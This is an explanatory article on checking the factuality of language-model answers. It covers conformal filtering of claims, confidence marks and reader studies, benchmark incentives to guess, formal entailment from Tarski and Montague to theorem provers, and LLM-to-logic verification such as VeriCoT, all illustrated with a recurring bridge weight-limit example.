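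The graph can also improve the scores. In one version, half of a claim's risk score comes from the claim itself and half from the median risk of the claims that depend on it. A claim with a risk of 0.2 on its own, whose dependents have a median risk of 0.6, would get 0.4. The idea is that doubtful consequences are a reason to doubt the claim that produced them.

On competition mathematics problems, the method made 90 per cent of answers correct by the stricter definition while keeping close to 80 per cent of the claims. Mohri and Hashimoto's method fell short of its targets when the researchers applied the same definition. They also asked GPT-4 to complete the shortened solutions. At the strictest setting, its error rate fell from 28 per cent to 10 per cent when it started from solutions with their premises intact, but only to 26 per cent when claims had been deleted individually.

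An error-free solution can still be incomplete. At the 90 per cent target, only 64 per cent of such solutions included the correct final result, the same share as with the older method. GPT-4o also had trouble drawing graphs for long solutions, and its graphs for biographies made no sense, because facts about a person's life mostly do not follow from one another.

### When new questions differ from the checked ones

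Both guarantees assume that the new question and the checked ones are exchangeable, which roughly means they could have come from the same source in any order. A threshold set using questions about modern road bridges may not suit questions about Victorian footbridges.

Even when the assumption holds, the guarantee applies only on average. If four fifths of a firm's questions concern motorway bridges and the system always answers those correctly, it can be wrong on half of the remaining questions and still reach 90 per cent. The result also depends on which answers people happened to check. When Mohri and Hashimoto set thresholds on half of each collection and tested them on the other half, the share of fully correct answers matched the target on average, but its standard deviation was about 9 percentage points.

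Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, deliberately broke the assumption. They set thresholds using GPT-4's claims and applied them to answers from other models. Accuracy could then fall below the target, most clearly in mathematics. In another test, they replaced some true claims in new answers with plausible false ones, and accuracy dropped sharply. Adding enough false claims to the checked examples restored accuracy, but the threshold became so strict that many more answers lost all their claims. The usual measure counts an empty answer as correct because it contains no errors.

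*Conformal Linguistic Calibration* (Jiang, Liu and Van Durme, 2025) describes a system that makes doubtful claims vaguer instead of deleting them. The system samples many answers to a question, groups those that mean the same, and starts with the most common group. It adds the groups closest in meaning until it has covered enough of the samples, then writes one statement that fits them all. Questions with checked answers determine how much it must cover. In the paper's example, a model that wrongly takes Los Angeles for the largest city in the United States answers "a coastal city", which is also true of New York, the correct answer. How useful a vaguer answer is depends on the reader's decision. A firm told that "the limit is between 10 and 15 tonnes" would know that a 20-tonne lorry is too heavy, but not whether a 13-tonne lorry is.

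### Why models guess instead of admitting doubt

A model could avoid much of this filtering by leaving out claims it is unsure of, but most tests reward guessing. Of the ten widely used tests that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine mark answers right or wrong, with no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a scale from 1 to 10, but under its instructions an admission of ignorance may score lower than a fair answer that contains confabulations.

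To remove this incentive, Kalai and colleagues propose that each question should state a confidence target *t*. A correct answer would earn 1 point, "I don't know" would earn nothing, and a wrong answer would lose *t*/(1 − *t*) points. If the model's chance of being right is *p*, its expected score for answering is:

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

This is positive only when *p* is greater than *t*. With a target of 0.9, a mistake loses 9 points, so a model that is 80 per cent likely to be right would lose 1 point on average by answering. Some national examinations, including India's JEE, use similar penalties. Kalai and colleagues want the instructions to state the target because the best policy depends on it. They also want the major tests to adopt such targets, since a separate test for confabulation would have little influence alongside them.

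This analysis shows what the tests reward, but not how much of the guessing they cause. Another possible cause is training that favours answers people like. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) cites a finding that models prioritise helpfulness and decisiveness over expressing uncertainty, and new marking rules might not change that. The proposal also requires a model to estimate its chance of being right accurately, because a model that estimates 95 per cent when the true figure is 60 will still guess. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that right, wrong and "I don't know" are crude categories. A penalty based on the harm of each mistake would be better in principle, but they consider it impractical because the harm depends on the user and the task.

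### Whether stated confidence matches accuracy

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that, for example, 80 per cent of the claims it makes with 80 per cent confidence are true. Kalai and colleagues reproduce charts of GPT-4's calibration on multiple-choice questions. The probabilities it gave to the options matched its accuracy well after the first stage of training, but less well after reinforcement learning, a later stage that rewards preferred answers. These probabilities are internal, and the confidence a model states in words can differ from them.

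*Consistent but Miscalibrated* describes a 2023 experiment in which models' stated confidence in their explanations averaged 94 per cent, regardless of the explanations' quality. It also cites 2025 research showing that models use hedging words inconsistently, though further training can improve this. In another 2025 study, models were less likely to explain probabilities when the situation was severe or the user sounded anxious, which is when a reader might need the explanation most.

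Chen and colleagues (2026) filtered claims by the models' stated confidence and let the models consult a reference text. Numerical scores worked better than yes-or-no verdicts, and averaging five attempts helped. Neither asking for reasoning first nor using a larger model reliably improved the results. A small entailment classifier matched or beat the models' stated confidence with less than a hundredth of the computation. Most of the models were small and open, so the strongest current systems may do better.

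A model's marks can be perfectly calibrated without helping readers tell its true claims from its false ones. This would happen if 70 per cent of its claims were true and it wrote "70 per cent" beside every one.

### How readers respond to marks

Readers don't agree on what a confidence score means. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, interviewed eight chatbot users. Some took a percentage as the chance that the answer was right. Others took it as the share of the answer that was right, or the share that came from the cited source. One thought that high confidence meant the system had already checked the answer, so she would not need to. Several switched between meanings during the interview.

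In an experiment with 5,151 people, the same team showed a chatbot's answers about gardening, mathematics and medicine with various marks or none. Confidence marks and sources had a small effect on how people judged the chatbot, but the effect disappeared once they learned whether the answer was correct. People were sceptical of the medical answers regardless of how they were marked.

Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, tested whether more detailed marks help. They gave 192 people eight hard medical questions with GPT-4o mini's answers, half of which were wrong. One group saw a single uncertainty score for the whole answer. A second saw a diagram of the main claim and the arguments for and against it, each with its own score, much like a marked grounding chain. A third saw individual words shaded according to how low a probability the model had assigned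 them, and a fourth saw no marks.

People who saw the diagram opened a link on about 32 per cent of questions, compared with 56 per cent for people who saw no marks, and also searched the web less often. Shaded words raised agreement with the model from 67 to 73 per cent. None of the marks improved accuracy, which stayed between 62 and 66 per cent. The scores may have been too poor to help, since models are often overconfident and word probabilities mix doubt about the facts with doubt about the phrasing.

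Hiding doubtful text may work better than marking it. In *Hide or Highlight*, Do and Geyer (2025) gave 148 IBM employees biographies in which 43 per cent of the facts were originally false. The employees then judged whether particular statements were true, and could check a Wikipedia page.

| What participants saw | Correct judgements | Trust in the system (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Original text, no marks | 78% | 3.22 |
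| False facts highlighted | 66% | 3.23 |
| True facts highlighted | 78% | 3.31 |
| False facts removed | 86% | 3.87 |
| False facts made vaguer | 90% | 3.87 |

For correct judgements, the only statistically significant differences were between highlighting the false facts and either removing them or making them vaguer. People had labelled the facts in advance, so the system did not have to detect which ones to hide. A real system would remove some true claims and leave some false ones, and readers might trust the result more than they should.

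Marks in long answers also create work for readers. *U-Lens* (2026) points out that readers still have to decide which uncertain passages matter for their task and what to do about them. The haulage firm, for example, has to take doubt about the bridge's weight limit seriously but can probably ignore doubt about the year it opened.

### A mark is also a claim

If a model writes "85 per cent" beside the bridge's weight limit, it makes a second claim, about how likely the first is to be true. It can confabulate that percentage as easily as the weight limit. It can also write "no support found" without having searched. Asking the model how confident it is in either mark only produces another number that needs support.

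Conformal factuality avoids part of this difficulty because its guarantee is based on claims that people have checked, so it holds even if the model's scores are inaccurate. But the guarantee applies to answers in general and can't show whether the claim about the Harlow bridge is true. "No support found" is easier to check. If the software logs its searches, the firm can see whether it looked for the inspection report.

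## What it takes to prove that one sentence entails another

Entailer uses a language model to score each link, and people who rate such links often disagree. A proof leaves less room for disagreement, because anyone can check each step against fixed rules. Proving a link requires an exact definition of entailment and a way to translate ordinary sentences into a form the rules apply to.

### Truth in every structure

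Premises entail a conclusion when the conclusion is true in every possible situation in which the premises are true. In *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model*, Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen (2022) imagine four situations, in which John has zero, one, two or three cats. "John has at least two cats" is true in the last two. "John has at least one cat" is also true in both, so the first sentence entails the second. The second does not entail the first, because only the second is true when John has exactly one cat.

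To extend this idea to a whole language, logicians rely on Alfred Tarski, who showed in the 1930s how to define truth for formulas. They describe a situation by listing the things in it and the basic predicates that apply to each. Logicians call such a description a model or a structure, and the second word avoids confusion with language models. Once a structure fixes the basic facts, the truth of longer formulas follows from their parts:

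- Lorry(a) is true if the predicate "Lorry" applies to the thing named a.
- ¬P ("not P") is true if P is not true.
- P ∧ Q ("P and Q") is true if both parts are true.
- P → Q ("if P, then Q") is true unless P is true and Q is false.
- ∀x P ("for every x, P") is true if P is true whichever thing x stands for.

Premises entail a conclusion if the conclusion is true in every structure in which all the premises are true. A single structure with true premises and a false conclusion disproves the entailment. But nobody can prove an entailment by checking every structure, because there are infinitely many.

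A proof can show that one sentence entails another without checking every possible situation. Each step applies a rule that never leads from true premises to a false conclusion, such as the rule that P and P → Q give Q. The rules depend only on the shape of the formulas, so a program can apply them without any information about what the formulas describe. Kurt Gödel proved in 1929 that such rules are enough to derive every entailment in first-order logic, the standard logic of "every", "some", "not", "and", "or" and "if".

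English sentences do not reliably show their logical form. "Lorries are heavy, and this is a lorry, so this is heavy" looks like a reasonable argument. "Lorries are common, and this is a lorry, so this is common" has the same grammar but makes no sense, since no single lorry can be common. A rule based only on English grammar would have to accept both arguments or neither.

A person can write formulas by hand for one argument, but a program that proves entailments between sentences in general needs a formula for each of the language's infinitely many sentences. It therefore needs compositional semantics, a set of rules that compute the meaning of any sentence from its words and how they combine. Quigley and Maynard say such rules should let a robot that has learned "left of" and "behind" separately understand "the red mug behind the bowl" in a kitchen it has never encountered.

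### Montague's method

In papers from 1970 and 1973, the American logician Richard Montague showed how to give rules of this kind for parts of English. Each word gets a meaning that can combine with others, and the grammar determines the order in which they combine. The table gives simplified meanings for the words in "every loaded lorry weighs more than 12 tonnes". The letter λ marks a gap, and filling the gap in `λx. Lorry(x)` with `a` gives `Lorry(a)`.

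| Words | Meaning | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| lorry | λx. Lorry(x) | States that x is a lorry |
| loaded | λP. λx. (Loaded(x) ∧ P(x)) | Adds "is loaded" to the noun's meaning |
| every | λP. λQ. ∀x (P(x) → Q(x)) | States that whatever meets condition P also meets condition Q |
| weighs | λM. λx. M(weight(x)) | Applies a condition on numbers to the weight of x in tonnes |
| more than 12 tonnes | λn. n > 12 | States that a number is above 12 |

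The derivation takes four steps:

1. "Loaded" combines with "lorry". The meaning of "lorry" fills the gap P, which gives λx. (Loaded(x) ∧ Lorry(x)).
2. "Weighs" combines with "more than 12 tonnes", which gives λx. weight(x) > 12.
3. "Every" combines with "loaded lorry", which gives λQ. ∀x ((Loaded(x) ∧ Lorry(x)) → Q(x)).
4. The result of step 2 fills the remaining gap Q.

The resulting formula is:

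∀x ((Loaded(x) ∧ Lorry(x)) → weight(x) > 12)

In words, anything that is both loaded and a lorry weighs more than 12 tonnes. The third step contains Montague's most influential idea. He treated "every loaded lorry" as a function that takes the meaning of a verb phrase and returns a complete statement. The phrase looks like a name, but there is no thing that it names. The same treatment works for "no lorry", "some lorry" and even "John", so they all combine with verbs in the same way.

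Montague's full system also covered time and merely possible situations, which the example leaves out. Quigley and Maynard point out that such methods combine meanings exactly, but that a person supplies those meanings. Nothing in the derivation connects the predicate "Lorry" to actual lorries.

### Proving the bridge conclusion

The same method, with a few simplifications, gives formulas for the bridge argument. Reported(n) means the inspection report gives n tonnes as the limit, "limit" stands for the actual limit, and Safe(x) means x can safely cross the Harlow bridge.

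| Claim | Formula |
|---|---|
| Premise 1: The report gives a limit of 12 tonnes. | Reported(12) |
| Premise 2: The report is right. | ∀n (Reported(n) → limit = n) |
| Premise 3: Every loaded lorry weighs more than 12 tonnes. | ∀x ((Loaded(x) ∧ Lorry(x)) → weight(x) > 12) |
| Premise 4: Nothing over the limit crosses safely. | ∀x (weight(x) > limit → ¬Safe(x)) |
| Conclusion: No loaded lorry can safely cross. | ∀x ((Loaded(x) ∧ Lorry(x)) → ¬Safe(x)) |

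The proof runs as follows:

1. Premise 2 holds for every number, so it holds for 12: Reported(12) → limit = 12.
2. This and premise 1 give limit = 12.
3. Take anything at all, call it a, and suppose that it is a loaded lorry.
4. By premise 3, weight(a) > 12.
5. Since the limit equals 12, weight(a) > limit.
6. By premise 4, ¬Safe(a).
7. So if a is a loaded lorry, it cannot safely cross. The argument used nothing else about a, so the same is true of everything, which is the conclusion.

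The original answer stated only premises 1 and 3. To show that it also needs premise 2, imagine a structure in which the report gives a limit of 12 tonnes but the actual limit is 40. The only loaded lorry weighs 20 tonnes and can cross safely. The report gives 12 tonnes, every loaded lorry weighs more than that, and nothing is over the actual limit, so premises 1, 3 and 4 are all true, but the conclusion is false.

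Premise 4 is also necessary. In another structure, the report is right, the limit is 12 tonnes, and the 20-tonne lorry crosses safely because the bridge can carry more than its limit. Premises 1, 2 and 3 are then true, but the conclusion is again false.

The structure with the 40-tonne limit also shows that "the report says the limit is 12 tonnes" does not entail "the limit is 12 tonnes". "The engineer knows that the limit is 12 tonnes" does entail it, so a program needs different rules for "say" and "know" to tell these cases apart. No rule of logic establishes premise 2, and whether to accept it depends on how trustworthy the report is.

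### Why no program covers a whole language

Montague's rules covered carefully chosen parts of English. Extending them to all of it is difficult for several reasons, beginning with sentences that have more than one formula. "Every lorry crossed a bridge" can mean either of these, where ∃y means "there is a y":

∀x (Lorry(x) → ∃y (Bridge(y) ∧ Crossed(x, y)))

∃y (Bridge(y) ∧ ∀x (Lorry(x) → Crossed(x, y)))

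"Every lorry crossed a bridge" can be translated into two logical formulas. The first allows each lorry to have crossed a different bridge, while the second requires them all to have crossed the same one. Linguists call this a quantifier scope ambiguity. The second formula entails the first, but the first does not entail the second, so a program that picks the wrong formula may prove something the writer didn't mean.

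Belief reports break the rule that a proof can replace a term with an equal one, which the bridge proof used to replace "12" with "limit". If the Harlow bridge is the oldest bridge in the county, a driver who doesn't know this can believe that the Harlow bridge is safe without believing that the oldest bridge in the county is safe. Gottlob Frege made a similar observation in 1892 about "the Morning Star" and "the Evening Star", which both refer to Venus.

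Neither "every" nor "some" captures the meaning of a generic statement. Most people would accept "lorries have diesel engines" even though some lorries are electric, so "every" is too strong. "Some" is too weak, because some lorries have broken windscreens but nobody would say "lorries have broken windscreens".

In a structure, each predicate must either apply or not apply to each thing, but vague words don't always settle which. For example, there is no exact weight at which a lorry becomes heavy. Removing a gram from a heavy lorry never seems to stop it being heavy, but if that were always true, we could keep removing grams until the lorry was empty and it would still count as heavy.

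What a word refers to can also depend on context. In "the lorry could not cross the bridge because it was too heavy", "it" means the lorry. With "weak" in place of "heavy", "it" means the bridge, although the grammar is the same. *Linguistic Generalizations are not Rules* (2025) adds that formal logic does not capture the difference between "and" and "but", or between "all", "every" and "each". The paper also disputes the view that entailment is central to every aspect of meaning.

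Even a perfect translation into logic can leave out background knowledge. From "the lorry is carrying 15 tonnes of gravel", anyone would conclude that the loaded lorry weighs more than 12 tonnes, but a proof needs the further premise that a loaded lorry weighs at least as much as its load. *In the Mood for Inference* (Noble, Blanck and Wijnholds, 2025) used a language model to write formulas for a theorem prover and found that adding world knowledge brought the verdicts closer to people's.

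Even if a program could translate every sentence into first-order logic and had all the background knowledge it needed, it could not always determine whether one sentence entails another. In 1936 Alonzo Church and Alan Turing independently proved that entailment in first-order logic is undecidable, which means that no program can answer correctly for every set of premises and every conclusion. A systematic search will eventually find a proof if the entailment holds, but it may never stop if the entailment fails. A prover that has found nothing after an hour may therefore need another minute, or may be searching for a proof that does not exist. A second program can sometimes show that the entailment fails by finding a structure that makes the premises true and the conclusion false, as with the 20-tonne lorry. But some failed entailments have only infinite counterexamples, which no search can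 be relied on to find.

### How far theorem provers got

Researchers have long measured their systems against FraCaS, a set of test problems that linguists wrote by hand. *FraCaS* stands for Framework for Computational Semantics, a European project that ran from 1993 to 1996. As *A Survey on Recognizing Textual Entailment as an NLP Evaluation* (2020) describes, the problems fall into nine groups, including quantifiers, adjectives and comparisons. There are 346 problems, each with one or more premises and a question whose answer is normally yes, no or unknown. *Logical Semantics, Dialogical Argumentation, and Textual Entailment* (2020) gives a simple one:

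- A Swede won a Nobel prize.
- Every Swede is a Scandinavian.
- Did a Scandinavian win a Nobel prize? (Yes)

Others need more careful word meanings. In one, the premises are "All elephants are large animals" and "Dumbo is a small elephant", and the question is whether Dumbo is a small animal. The correct answer is no, because "small" here means small for an elephant. If "small" worked like "loaded" in the derivation above, Dumbo would be small and an animal, and it would wrongly follow that he is a small animal.

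Entailment was much harder to prove in ordinary text. In 2005 Johan Bos and Katja Markert ran a theorem prover on a new public test of textual entailment, with sentences taken mostly from news. It found proofs for only a small share of the pairs that people had judged to be entailments, largely because it lacked background knowledge. Such tests also use a looser standard than proof, because they count an inference as correct if it is very probable, even if it isn't certain.

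Douglas Lenat started the Cyc project in 1984 to supply this kind of knowledge by hand. Over the following decades, its staff wrote millions of everyday facts and rules in a logical language. Even a collection of that size leaves gaps, because ordinary texts depend on an enormous number of facts that nobody thinks to write down.

FraCaS problems require little outside knowledge, and results on them improved steadily. Bernardy and Chatzikyriakidis (2021), in *Applied Temporal Analysis*, built the first logical system applied to all nine groups of problems. The system turns grammatical analyses into formulas by Montague's method and passes them to Coq, a program that checks formal proofs. They compared it with two earlier versions and with systems by Bos, by Koji Mineshima and colleagues, and by Lasha Abzianidze.

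| System | Year | Problems attempted | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nutcracker (Bos) | 2008 | 174 | 50% |
| Mineshima and colleagues | 2015 | 174 | 69% |
| Abzianidze | 2015 | 89 | 85% |
| Coq system, first version | 2017 | 174 | 83% |
| Coq system, second version | 2019 | 259 | 89% |
| Coq system with rules for time | 2021 | 329 | 81% |

The percentages are not directly comparable, because each system attempted a different selection of problems. The 81 per cent was the best result that Bernardy and Chatzikyriakidis knew of for a logical system on the whole set. But their system started from grammatical analyses that other researchers had prepared, rather than parsing the sentences itself. People also helped construct the proofs, although Coq checked them. And since there was no set of unseen problems, the researchers could adjust their rules to fit the test.

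Bernardy and Chatzikyriakidis's treatment of time shows how hidden premises can get built into a prover. In FraCaS, "Smith wrote a novel in 1991" contradicts "Smith wrote it in 1992", but not "Smith wrote a novel in 1992", since that could be another novel. To get both answers, they added the rule that the same person does the same thing to the same object only once. They acknowledge that logic doesn't guarantee this, because someone can leave at one o'clock, come back and leave again at four. They applied the rule everywhere because it happens to hold throughout FraCaS.

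Adding rules for one part of the language can also make a system worse at handling another. The 2019 version answered 87 per cent of the problems about comparisons correctly, but the version with rules for time answered only 65 per cent correctly. In one problem that the later version failed, the premises are that ITEL won more orders than APCOM did and that APCOM won ten. It follows that ITEL won at least eleven, but the system could not conclude this because it handled the time of winning before filling in the words missing after "did".

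Other systems begin with the raw sentence and work out its grammar themselves. *Logical Inferences with Comparatives and Generalized Quantifiers* (2020) describes one that got 84 per cent of the comparison problems right. A related system, in *Combining Event Semantics and Degree Semantics for Natural Language Inference* (2020), reached nearly 100 per cent on the FraCaS problems it covered. But on another test it wrongly inferred "the secretary admired the athlete" from "probably the secretary admired the athlete", because its rules treated "probably" like any other adverb.

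Work of this kind continues partly because researchers can learn from its errors. Tomita, Matsubara and colleagues (2025) built a system for Japanese in which each computational step corresponds to an assumption of a linguistic theory, so a wrong answer can show which assumption needs revising.

There is less evidence about how language models do on FraCaS. Avais, de Paiva and Real (2026), in *Textual Inference in Portuguese*, translated seven of the problems and gave each one to the free version of ChatGPT ten times in August 2025. Its most frequent answer was correct on six. In the seventh, the premises were that everyone who lives in Canada is free to travel around Europe and that everyone who lives in Canada lives in North America. The question was whether all North American residents have the same freedom. The correct answer is "unknown", but ChatGPT answered "no" every time. It may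 have answered from facts about travel instead of from the premises. Seven problems are too few for a comparison with the provers, and newer models may do better.

A language model can correctly judge whether one sentence entails another without proving it. *Simple Linguistic Inferences of Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2023) reports a manual check of ChatGPT's reasoning on simple inferences, in which the model reached the correct answer through faulty reasoning in about 24 per cent of the cases.

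### Reasoning on the sentence itself

Natural logic works by replacing words in a sentence and tracking how each replacement affects its truth, without translating the sentence into a formula. If every lorry weighs more than 12 tonnes, then every loaded lorry does too, so the term after "every" can safely be made narrower. Every lorry also weighs more than 10 tonnes, so the rest of the sentence can be made broader. After "no", both parts can be made narrower. If no lorry can cross, then no loaded lorry can cross at night.

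A program can apply these rules if it has a record of which words make a position narrow or broad, and which expressions are broader than others. *LangPro* (2017) presents a prover that combines natural logic with a more powerful formal logic. Fewer than 3 per cent of its verdicts of entailment or contradiction were wrong. Such a prover returns "unknown" when it finds no proof, so its definite answers can be very reliable even if it misses many entailments.

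ProoFVer, a fact-checking system from 2022, uses natural logic by having a neural network list the replacements that turn the evidence into the claim and label each one. Suppose the evidence is "the Harlow bridge has a limit of 12 tonnes" and the claim is "the Harlow bridge has a limit of 20 tonnes". The network should label the replacement of 12 with 20 as a change to something incompatible, and a fixed procedure would then return "refuted". If the claim were "the Harlow bridge has a weight limit", the change would be to something broader, and the verdict would be "supported".

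Kekatos, Nestoridis and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, emphasise that the verdict depends only on the displayed list. The stated reasons are therefore faithful, meaning that they in fact produced the answer. They also report that ProoFVer scored 13.2 percentage points higher than the next best model on examples that researchers altered to change the correct answer. But faithful reasons can still be wrong. If the network mislabels a change, the fixed procedure will produce a wrong verdict, although a reader can find the faulty line.

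Natural logic works on the sentence itself, which also limits what it can prove. Bernardy and Chatzikyriakidis note that an early natural logic system skipped every FraCaS problem with more than one premise and got 59 per cent of the others right. The bridge proof combines four premises, and no series of replacements in just one of them leads to the conclusion. Translation into formulas handles such arguments easily, but it adds a risk that natural logic avoids, because the proof is then about the formulas, and a wrong translation can go unnoticed.

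### Whether text alone teaches entailment

Language models receive neither formulas nor rules of proof in their basic training, which consists of predicting text. Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen asked whether the probabilities of sentences could nevertheless reveal which sentences entail which. They first imagined writers who choose at random among all the sentences they believe to be true. For such writers, sentence x entails sentence y if and only if:

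p(x, then y) = p(x, then x)

In other words, after saying x, the writer is just as likely to say y as to repeat x. If x entails y, then y is true whenever x is, so the two are equally likely to come next. If x does not entail y, then x can be true while y is false. A writer who believes x is true and y is false might repeat x but would never continue with y, which makes the right-hand side larger.

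Real writers do not choose true sentences at random. The researchers therefore considered writers who try to be informative and brief, following norms that the philosopher Paul Grice described. Such writers gain nothing by stating something their readers can already infer. The test becomes:

p(x, then y) / p(x, then end) = p(y, then y) / p(y, then end)

"End" means the text stops there. Dividing by the probability of stopping helps cancel out differences in how common the two sentences are. The equation holds exactly when adding y after x is as uninformative as repeating y. A language model that had learned the probabilities perfectly would therefore contain enough information to decide whether any sentence entails another.

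No model learns sentence probabilities perfectly. Merrill and colleagues estimated that testing entailments between four-word sentences by counting how often sentences occur would require about 10¹⁰ sentences, roughly the amount of text used to train GPT-3. Ten-word sentences would require about 10¹⁷, ten million times as many. A language model can estimate probabilities for sentences that weren't in its training data, but the test depends on how likely people are to write the same sentence twice in a row. People hardly ever do this, so training does little to make those estimates accurate.

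Merrill, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?*, later tried the test on models from GPT-2 to Llama 2. It detected entailment better than chance, but mostly in the opposite direction to the one the theory predicts. In theory, an entailed sentence is less likely to come next, but the models usually assigned it a higher probability. The original direction worked better only for some kinds of sentence, such as those with "and" or "or".

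The researchers traced this to the assumption that writers avoid all repetition. Such writers would produce a sentence that followed from the five before it at most a few times in 100,000. In books, news, reviews and other texts, between 0.24 and 1.88 per cent of sentences did so, because people repeat themselves for many reasons, such as to explain a point. So the models had picked up information about entailment, but the exact equation does not describe how people write.

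Bouyamourn (2023), in *Why LLMs Hallucinate, And How To Get (Evidential) Closure*, proves that the most probable sentence a model produces may be false even if every sentence in its training text is true. The proof uses two possible worlds in which all the training sentences are true, but a new sentence is true in one and false in the other. Because training uses only the text, which is the same in both worlds, the model produces the same sentence in both and is wrong in one of them.

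The two results are compatible. Whether one sentence entails another depends on every possible situation, not just the actual one, so a model could have perfect information about which sentences entail "the limit is below 15 tonnes" and none about the actual limit on the Harlow bridge. Bouyamourn's theorem also establishes only that errors are possible, not how often they occur. In practice, the facts influence what people write, so if the bridge had a different limit, the reports about it would probably be different too.

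The theorem also treats each sentence as a single unit, and Bouyamourn leaves the meanings of a sentence's parts for later work. It therefore misses cases where the imagined world in which the new sentence is false cannot exist. If the training text contained all four bridge premises, they could not all be true while the conclusion was false. Bouyamourn's remedy has the same limitation. It would let a model state only claims it has evidence for, or paraphrases of them, and would replace everything else with "I don't know". The bridge conclusion follows from the four premises but paraphrases none of them, so the system would withhold it.

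### A proved claim can still mislead

Logicians call an argument sound if its premises are true and entail its conclusion. Chan, Gaizauskas and Zhao (2026), in *Logical Soundness is not a Reliable Criterion for Neurosymbolic Fact-Checking with LLMs*, argue that the conclusion of a sound argument can still mislead, because people infer more from a sentence than it entails. Their examples are about tariffs, but the same steps work for the bridge. If it is true that the council will lower the limit on the Harlow bridge, then each claim in the table follows by the rules of logic.

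| Claim that follows | What a reader would probably infer |
|---|---|
| The council will lower the limit on the Harlow bridge or on some other bridges. | It may lower the limit on other bridges. |
| The council will lower the limit, and the council will lower the limit. | It will lower the limit twice. |
| If it rains tomorrow, the council will lower the limit. | If it stays dry, the council will not. |
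| It is possible that the council will lower the limit. | It is also possible that it will not. |

The third claim follows because P → Q is true whenever Q is true, whatever P is. People rarely use "if" this way. Chan and colleagues worry that a fact-checking program will approve such a sentence when someone else writes it, though they do not expect the program to invent one.

The haulage firm could be misled in the same way. "No loaded lorry can safely cross the Harlow bridge" suggests that an empty lorry can, but none of the four premises supports this. An empty lorry that weighed 13 tonnes would also be over the limit.

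Kekatos and colleagues agree that this limits formal methods, but they think it matters less for claims about numbers. They cite VeriFin, which uses formal logic to check financial claims against company filings. It accepted none of 600 incorrect claims, while the systems it was compared with accepted between 6 and 92.

Chan and colleagues propose that a language model should list what readers are likely to infer from a claim. A formal system would then try to prove each inference, and each failure would lower the claim's score. For the bridge answer, the list might include "an empty lorry can cross safely". The system would fail to prove this, so the firm would be warned not to rely on that inference.

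The proposal could also penalise harmless claims. If a trusted source states that the council may lower the limit, readers will naturally infer that it also may not. Chan and colleagues themselves consider this kind of inference acceptable, but it does not follow in formal logic, so an exact quotation from the source would lose points.

The method also depends on language models predicting what people infer, and some evidence suggests they do this badly. *Tracing the ongoing emergence of human-like reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) found that the models it tested captured the truth conditions of "if" sentences but struggled to interpret them as people do. People who hear "if you're hungry, there are biscuits on the table" understand that the biscuits are there whether or not they are hungry, but the models rarely interpreted such sentences this way.

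## Translating sentences into logic and checking the translation

A prover that relies on hand-written grammar rules can't handle a sentence its rules don't cover, but a language model will write a formula for almost any sentence. Since 2023 many researchers have used a language model to write the formulas and a solver to prove the conclusion from them. Liangming Pan and colleagues published an early example, Logic-LM, in 2023. If the solver returned an error message, the model used it to revise the formulas. This helps with formulas that break the rules of the notation, but a well-formed formula with the wrong meaning produces no error message.

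### Turning each step of an argument into a formula

Feng, Weir and colleagues (2025), in *VeriCoT*, apply this method to a model's written reasoning, one step at a time:

1. A model translates the step into a formula.
2. A solver checks whether the formulas established so far contradict the step or entail it.
3. If they do neither, the model proposes further premises from the question, a source document or common sense, and translates those too.
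4. The solver discards any premise that contradicts the established formulas, then checks whether the rest entail the step.
5. A model judges whether the source supports each premise or, for common sense, whether the premise is acceptable.

To test for entailment, the solver adds the step's negation and searches for a situation in which all the formulas are true. If none exists, the step follows.

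In the paper's example, Charlie was born in 2005, lives with his parent Bob, and may qualify for a benefit. One step in the reasoning is that Charlie is at most 18 in 2023. This does not follow from his birth year alone, so the model adds the premise that a person's age is at most the current year minus their birth year.

Given the bridge answer, VeriCoT would find that the two stated claims do not entail the conclusion, so the model would have to propose the two hidden premises. This is an advantage over a lenient judge, who would let them go unstated. But the system accepts the new premises because a model judges them acceptable, without anyone comparing them with the bridge.

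Feng and colleagues tested VeriCoT with Claude 3.5 Sonnet on three collections of questions.

| Questions | Reasoning that passed | Correct answers when the reasoning passed | Correct answers overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter (small sets of facts and rules) | 45.2% | 94.1% | 75.8% |
| BioASQ (biomedical research) | 25.3% | 84.3% | 81.4% |
| SARA (tax law) | 15.2% | 87.0% | 80.0% |

Passing the check was good evidence that an answer was correct on ProofWriter, but added little on the biomedical questions. Failing was even weaker evidence that an answer was wrong, since most of the tax answers were correct even though most of the reasoning behind them failed. In a version of the system that added no premises, at most 3.3 per cent of the reasoning passed on any dataset, so nearly all of it depended on unstated premises.

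Feng and colleagues mistakenly write that the solver would report a contradiction if the step had put Charlie at no more than 15. The added premise sets only an upper limit of 18, which is consistent with 15, so the step would instead fail for lack of support. A reader would see a contradiction because they know that someone born in 2005 was 17 or 18 in 2023, but the formulas don't include that fact.

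### A valid proof from a wrong translation

Suppose a sign at the Harlow bridge reads "A lorry over 12 tonnes may cross only with an escort". This makes an escort necessary, so the correct formula is:

∀x ((Lorry(x) ∧ weight(x) > 12 ∧ MayCross(x)) → Escorted(x))

A model could easily reverse the condition:

∀x ((Lorry(x) ∧ weight(x) > 12 ∧ Escorted(x)) → MayCross(x))

The haulage firm now asks whether a 40-tonne lorry with an escort may cross. The solver has Lorry(a), weight(a) = 40 and Escorted(a), applies the reversed rule, and concludes MayCross(a). The proof is valid and works for any escorted lorry over 12 tonnes. But the sign does not say that an escort is enough, and another rule might ban everything over 30 tonnes.

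The two formulas differ in both directions, as these situations show. Each contains only one lorry.

| Situation | Correct formula | Reversed formula |
|---|---|---|
| A 40-tonne lorry has an escort but may not cross. | True | False |
| A 15-tonne lorry has no escort and may cross. | False | True |

The reversed formula therefore permits crossings that the sign forbids. The solver can't detect this error because it never receives the sentence, and its guarantee covers only the formula.

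*FOL-Proof* (Clark and Katz, 2026) lists other mistakes that researchers have found in models' translations, such as dropped negations, wrong quantifiers and clauses that aren't in the source. It also cites an audit in which up to 48 per cent of sentences had more than one legitimate formula, so checking a translation against a single reference formula can reject a correct one.

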